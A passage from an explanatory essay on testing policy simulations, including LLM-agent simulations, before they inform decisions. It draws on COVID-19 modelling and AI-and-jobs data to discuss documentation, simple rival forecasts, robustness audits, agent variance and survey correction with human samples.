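The obvious way to test a simulation of AI and jobs is to compare it with employment data, but researchers disagree about what has already happened. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs in the United States was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late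 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of people employed. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

These findings may all be correct, because they describe different countries and different quantities. For example, a gap of 19% doesn't mean that 19% of jobs have gone. If employment fell 11% in exposed jobs and grew 10% elsewhere, the gap would be 19%, since 89 is 19% below 110. A fall in hiring can also take years to show up in total employment, especially if few people leave their jobs.

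Supporters of a simulation that predicted "fewer opportunities for young workers" could therefore cite the American and French data, while critics could cite the Canadian data. Even a precise forecast would be hard to score, because all three studies sort jobs by their exposure to AI, and a correct forecast can look wrong if the measure of exposure puts the wrong jobs in the exposed group.

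## What should a simulation pass before it guides policy?

Forecasts about AI and jobs are hard to score partly because nobody agreed beforehand which measure to use. Choosing one in advance takes almost no effort. Other tests take weeks of work or months of waiting, and each would have caught a different failure in the COVID-19 models or the simulations with LLM agents.

### A written purpose and comparison

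The easiest test is for the team to write a page stating which decision the simulation should inform, which policies it compares, and what else changes between them. Squazzoni and colleagues list seven purposes a model can serve: prediction, explanation, description, theoretical exposition, illustration, social learning and analogy. A model that is good enough for one of these can be useless for another, so "to inform policy" is too vague a purpose.

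A written comparison would probably have kept the UK inquiry from crediting the lockdown alone with preventing 23,000 deaths. Writing down the purpose would also have exposed the confusion over the government's aim in early March 2020, but a team can only write such a page if the government knows what it wants.

### Runnable code and a full description

Outsiders should be able to run the simulation and get the published numbers. In early 2020, this test would have shown that CovidSim's results depended on which computer ran it. It would also have provided the same reassurance as CODECHECK's independent check in May, but sooner.

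Readers also need a description in words. The usual format for ABMs is ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details), which Volker Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2006. The overview gives the model's purpose, the properties of its agents and the order of events. The design concepts explain the ideas behind the model, such as which patterns should emerge from the agents' behaviour. The details cover the starting conditions, the input data and the submodels, which are the rules or equations for each process. Another modeller should be able to rebuild the program from a complete description.

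Many model descriptions are incomplete. Zhou He, who proposes a more structured format in *VISA* (2026), adds that ODD's reliance on ordinary prose leaves much room for interpretation. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) compares the problem to a tragedy of the commons, because everyone benefits from good documentation but each author has to do the work.

ODD also has no place for a prompt, because its developers had hand-written rules in mind. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) proposes five additions, which cover the agents' memory and possible actions, the exact text of the personas, the exact version and settings of each LLM, the steps that build a prompt and turn the answer into an action, and the validation. The fourth includes what the program does with unusable answers and how often they occur.

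Downes and colleagues then checked whether someone else could rebuild 28 published simulations. For 77% of the items about building prompts and interpreting answers, a reader would have to guess at least part of the procedure. No study fully specified its main call to the LLM. Studies that drew policy conclusions scored 0.72 out of 2 on the prompt and answer items, compared with 1.00 for studies of social mechanisms, but this gap is only suggestive because it rests on 20 studies and one person's coding.

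Downes and colleagues also showed how much one missed detail can matter. In a published game, 24 LLM agents repeatedly choose between two letters and earn points when they match their partner. Under the original instructions, the LLM answers as an outside observer predicting a player's choice. When they rebuilt the game this way, 7 of 20 runs settled on the letter that individual agents tended to favour. When they told the LLM that it was the player, all 20 runs settled on that letter, about three times as fast. They used a different LLM from the original study, so the result applies to their version of the game.

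The documentation for their own study required one configuration file and a results section. Old programs take more work, as CovidSim did when engineers from Microsoft and GitHub helped to restructure it. Keeping the LLM at one version can be harder still, because a company may change or withdraw it. A team can avoid this by downloading a model and keeping a copy, but Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that the largest proprietary models have tended to imitate people best.

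### A simple rival and new data

The simulation should then beat the simplest method that could do the same job, such as a forecast of no change, the most common survey answer, or a rule that cuts contacts when hospital admissions rise. The French study of LLM-chosen contacts lacked a comparison with a rule of that last kind, which takes only a few lines of code to write. The main drawback for the team is that the comparison may show it doesn't need the simulation.

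The data for this contest should date from after the LLM's training, because otherwise a good score may reflect data leakage. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared LLMs with people, and only one of those studies had tested new scenarios in this way. The team may have to wait for new data again whenever it switches to a newer LLM, because the new model's training may include the old test data.

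For some questions, a researcher can avoid the wait by defining a complete set of scenarios, such as every combination of group size and budget in a cooperation game, and trying a random sample of them on real people. The LLM's accuracy on the sample is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole set, even if it has memorised some of the scenarios, as long as the researcher didn't use the sample to choose the prompt. The estimate doesn't apply to scenarios outside the set.

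The test should include policies that had no effect. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison of LLMs with 156 psychology and management experiments. The LLMs reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A simulation tested only on successful policies could score well and still predict that nearly every proposal will work.

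The team should also publish its predictions before the outcome is known, as Verasight did for the Senate elections. This would rule out forecasts made with hindsight, like the Edinburgh rerun of CovidSim. For a scenario projection, the team has to register the assumed conditions too, and it should commit to rerunning the unchanged model with the conditions that actually occur. Registration costs little money, but it makes failures public.

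### Varying prompts, personas and models

Ye and colleagues found that their agents cooperated far less when a list replaced a paragraph. They propose an audit scheme called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), in which the amount of testing depends on how much the researchers want to claim.

| Level of claim | Invented example | Testing required |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory probe | Sick pay may have side effects worth studying | Enough to show that the result doesn't come from one prompt, one run or one LLM |
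| Mechanism | Infections come in waves because people relax when deaths fall | Changes to the agents, their memory, their interactions, the environment and the measurements |
| Policy | Sick pay would cut infections by a fifth | The most demanding audit, because readers may take simulated effects for reliable predictions |

Before seeing any results, the team writes down its claim, the changes it will make to the simulation, which of those changes should affect the result, and how far the result may move before the claim fails. A change may alter the simulated world, such as who knows whom, or only the text that describes it, such as the order of the instructions. After seeing the results, the team classifies the claim as robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive.

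Suppose sick pay reduces infections in a simulation, but only in cities with crowded housing. The claim is then scope-limited, and the mayor of such a city might still use it. If the effect appears only when the agents' personas are written as bullet lists, the claim is implementation-sensitive and no mayor should use it. An audit like this would have flagged the prompt in which financial security seemed to make agents go out to work.

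Audits of this kind can be expensive. Testing four LLMs with five persona layouts and five wordings means running 100 combinations. Larooij and Törnberg calculated a cost of $5 per run for 100 agents, so running each combination 30 times would cost $15,000. Ye and colleagues accept that no study can test everything, and suggest concentrating on the changes most likely to affect the claim and listing what remains untested. They also acknowledge that a robust result still needs outside evidence before anyone applies it to people, since a simulation can be wrong in the same way every time.

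### Do the agents vary enough?

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a fault that an audit of prompts could miss. If agents all give the typical answer, they may keep giving it however the researcher words the question, so their lack of variety can make a simulation look robust.

They say researchers should match their validation to the amount of variety the question requires, report the agents' variance as well as their average, and claim only qualitative patterns in the group if the variance is too low. As a rule of thumb, they suggest imagining that every agent is replaced with the population average. If the question still has an answer, low variety may not matter much. For example, it would still be possible to answer whether average contacts fall as cases rise, but not whether a compliance campaign would end an epidemic, because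 that depends on how many people are ignoring the rules.

Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies, 14 of which compared their agents with evidence about people. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variance, and most of those nine found it lower than in humans. Nine of the 21 studies asked questions that needed a lot of variety, and only four of those checked both the average and the variance.

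A simulation whose agents vary too little might support the claim that an epidemic will come in waves, but not an estimate of how many hospital beds will be filled at the peak. A team can support that estimate by showing that its agents vary as people do. This requires human data, which are plentiful for economic games but scarce for social networks.

### Several independent teams

A second team can catch coding errors, and combining models can widen uncertainty ranges that are too narrow, as the US Scenario Modeling Hub's ensemble did. Teams that use the same LLM are not independent, though, because their agents share its errors. At least one team should therefore use no LLM.

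Apart from money, the cost is delay, as with SPI-M-O's fatality estimate.

### Correcting the agents with a small human sample

Researchers can also repair some errors after the simulation has run. The correction that van Loon and Kanopka propose for simulated surveys is a form of prediction-powered inference, which combines many cheap predictions with a few real observations. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, write the estimate of an average as

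(average prediction in the large group) + (average of real answer − prediction in the small group)

Suppose 10,000 agents answer a yes-or-no question and 62% say yes. The team also asks 400 real people from the same population and builds a simulated twin of each. If 52% of the real people and 60% of their twins say yes, the twins are 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 8 = 54%.

The precision of this estimate depends on how often the twins match their own people. Its standard error is

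√(V₁/10,000 + V₂/400)

where V₁ is the variance of the agents' answers and V₂ is the variance of the gap between each person's answer and the twin's. With yes as 1 and no as 0, V₁ is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. The gap is 0 when a person and a twin agree, and 1 or −1 when they don't. If they disagree 30% of the time, V₂ is 0.30 − 0.08², or about 0.29, and the standard error is about 2.8 points. The 400 people alone would give √(0.52 × 0.48/400), or 2.5 points. Adding 10,000 agents has therefore made the estimate less precise. If the twins disagree with their people only 10% of the time, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points, which would otherwise take about 970 real people. The break-even point is a disagreement of about 25%.

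Hullman and colleagues describe a refinement that avoids the loss. It starts from the real people's 52% and adds only part of the difference between the two simulated groups:

52 + λ × (62 − 60)

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the 54% above, and setting it to 0 leaves the agents out. With 30% disagreement, a λ of about 0.4 gives the most precise estimate, which is 52.8% with a standard error of 2.3 points. This is as precise as if the team had surveyed roughly 470 people instead of 400.

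Gains in real studies have been about as modest. In one that Hullman and colleagues cite, adding 100,000 LLM predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas made the data at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. Across 83 outcomes from two American surveys, Wei and Zhu found that conventional machine-learning models raised the effective sample size by about 7% to 12%, and LLMs raised it by less.

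The correction is more valuable for removing bias. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found that even a small number of human answers can reduce biases from the choice of prompt or model. Such biases can distort results even when most of the agents' answers are accurate. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which 90% of an LLM's labels were correct, yet the 95% ranges calculated from them contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when errors are more common in one of the groups being compared.

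### Why the correction fails for an untried policy

The 8-point correction came from real answers, but there are no real responses yet to a policy that no government has tried. A team would be guessing if it assumed that its agents would also be 8 points too high under the new policy.

Suppose that without sick pay, 60% of the twins stay at home when ill, but only 52% of the real people do. With sick pay, 70% of the twins stay at home. Subtracting the same 8 points gives a corrected prediction of 62%. But if the simulation understates how much people worry about money, the real figure might be 75%, and the corrected prediction would be further off than the original 70%.

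Wei and Zhu warn that the method doesn't justify extrapolating to a different population. In a 2025 blog post, Jessica Hullman similarly suggests that LLMs may do well at filling in missing survey answers, but she sees no reason to expect good results in new scenarios. Surveying people about the proposed policy would correct only the agents' predictions of what people say they would do. A trial in a few towns would show how people actually behave, and the team could then correct its predictions for similar towns. Some policies can't be tested this way. For instance, a lockdown in one town can't show the effect of a national lockdown, because the virus keeps arriving from outside.

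### Checking the wording

Before publication, someone who knows the analysis should check every sentence that reports a result against it, including those in the summary and press release. Each sentence should name the same policy and outcome as the analysis, keep the range, and use a verb that the evidence supports. This check would have caught "established" in the inquiry's summary, and perhaps the headline that described jobs exposed to AI as jobs it could replace. It can take as little as one question to a modeller.

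Wu and colleagues found a few overstatements in research papers too. In a 2025 paper on trading agents, Lopez-Lira wrote that the paper "presents a realistic simulated stock market" without comparing the market with a real one. Dave and colleagues avoided such overstatement by presenting their simulation only as a source of hypotheses.

### Would these demands silence models in an emergency?

In March 2020, Squazzoni and colleagues wrote that the need for a rapid response was "largely incompatible" with the normal scientific process of peer review, testing and replication. Imperial wrote Report 9 in about four days. If ministers had considered only models that had passed every test, they would have had none and would have relied on their own guesses, which are even harder to check.

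Weaker evidence can still support weaker claims. The conclusion that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals was secure enough to take to ministers immediately. The figure of 8,700 deaths under suppression depended on much shakier assumptions about behaviour and timing. The team could have said that suppression would prevent far more deaths than mitigation, and waited to give a precise number until it had tested those assumptions.

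A team can do several of the tests within four days. It can state the purpose, compare the result with a simple calculation, release the code as it is and check the wording. Documentation and audits belong in the years between emergencies. CovidSim dated from 2005, so its developers had 15 years to document it. Squazzoni and colleagues rejected missing data as an excuse for leaving out behaviour.

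A new epidemic makes it easier to test forecasts from simulations with LLM agents, because each week's data come from after the LLM was trained. A team could register a forecast every Monday, compare its accuracy with that of a forecast of no change, and make stronger claims as its record improved.

Officials may ignore a cautious claim, as they seem to have done when SAGE labelled a 1% fatality rate a "reasonable worst case". Modellers can reduce that risk by reporting the effects of delay alongside the uncertainty. In mid-March 2020, they could have told ministers that the death toll was uncertain but that waiting another week would more than triple daily infections.
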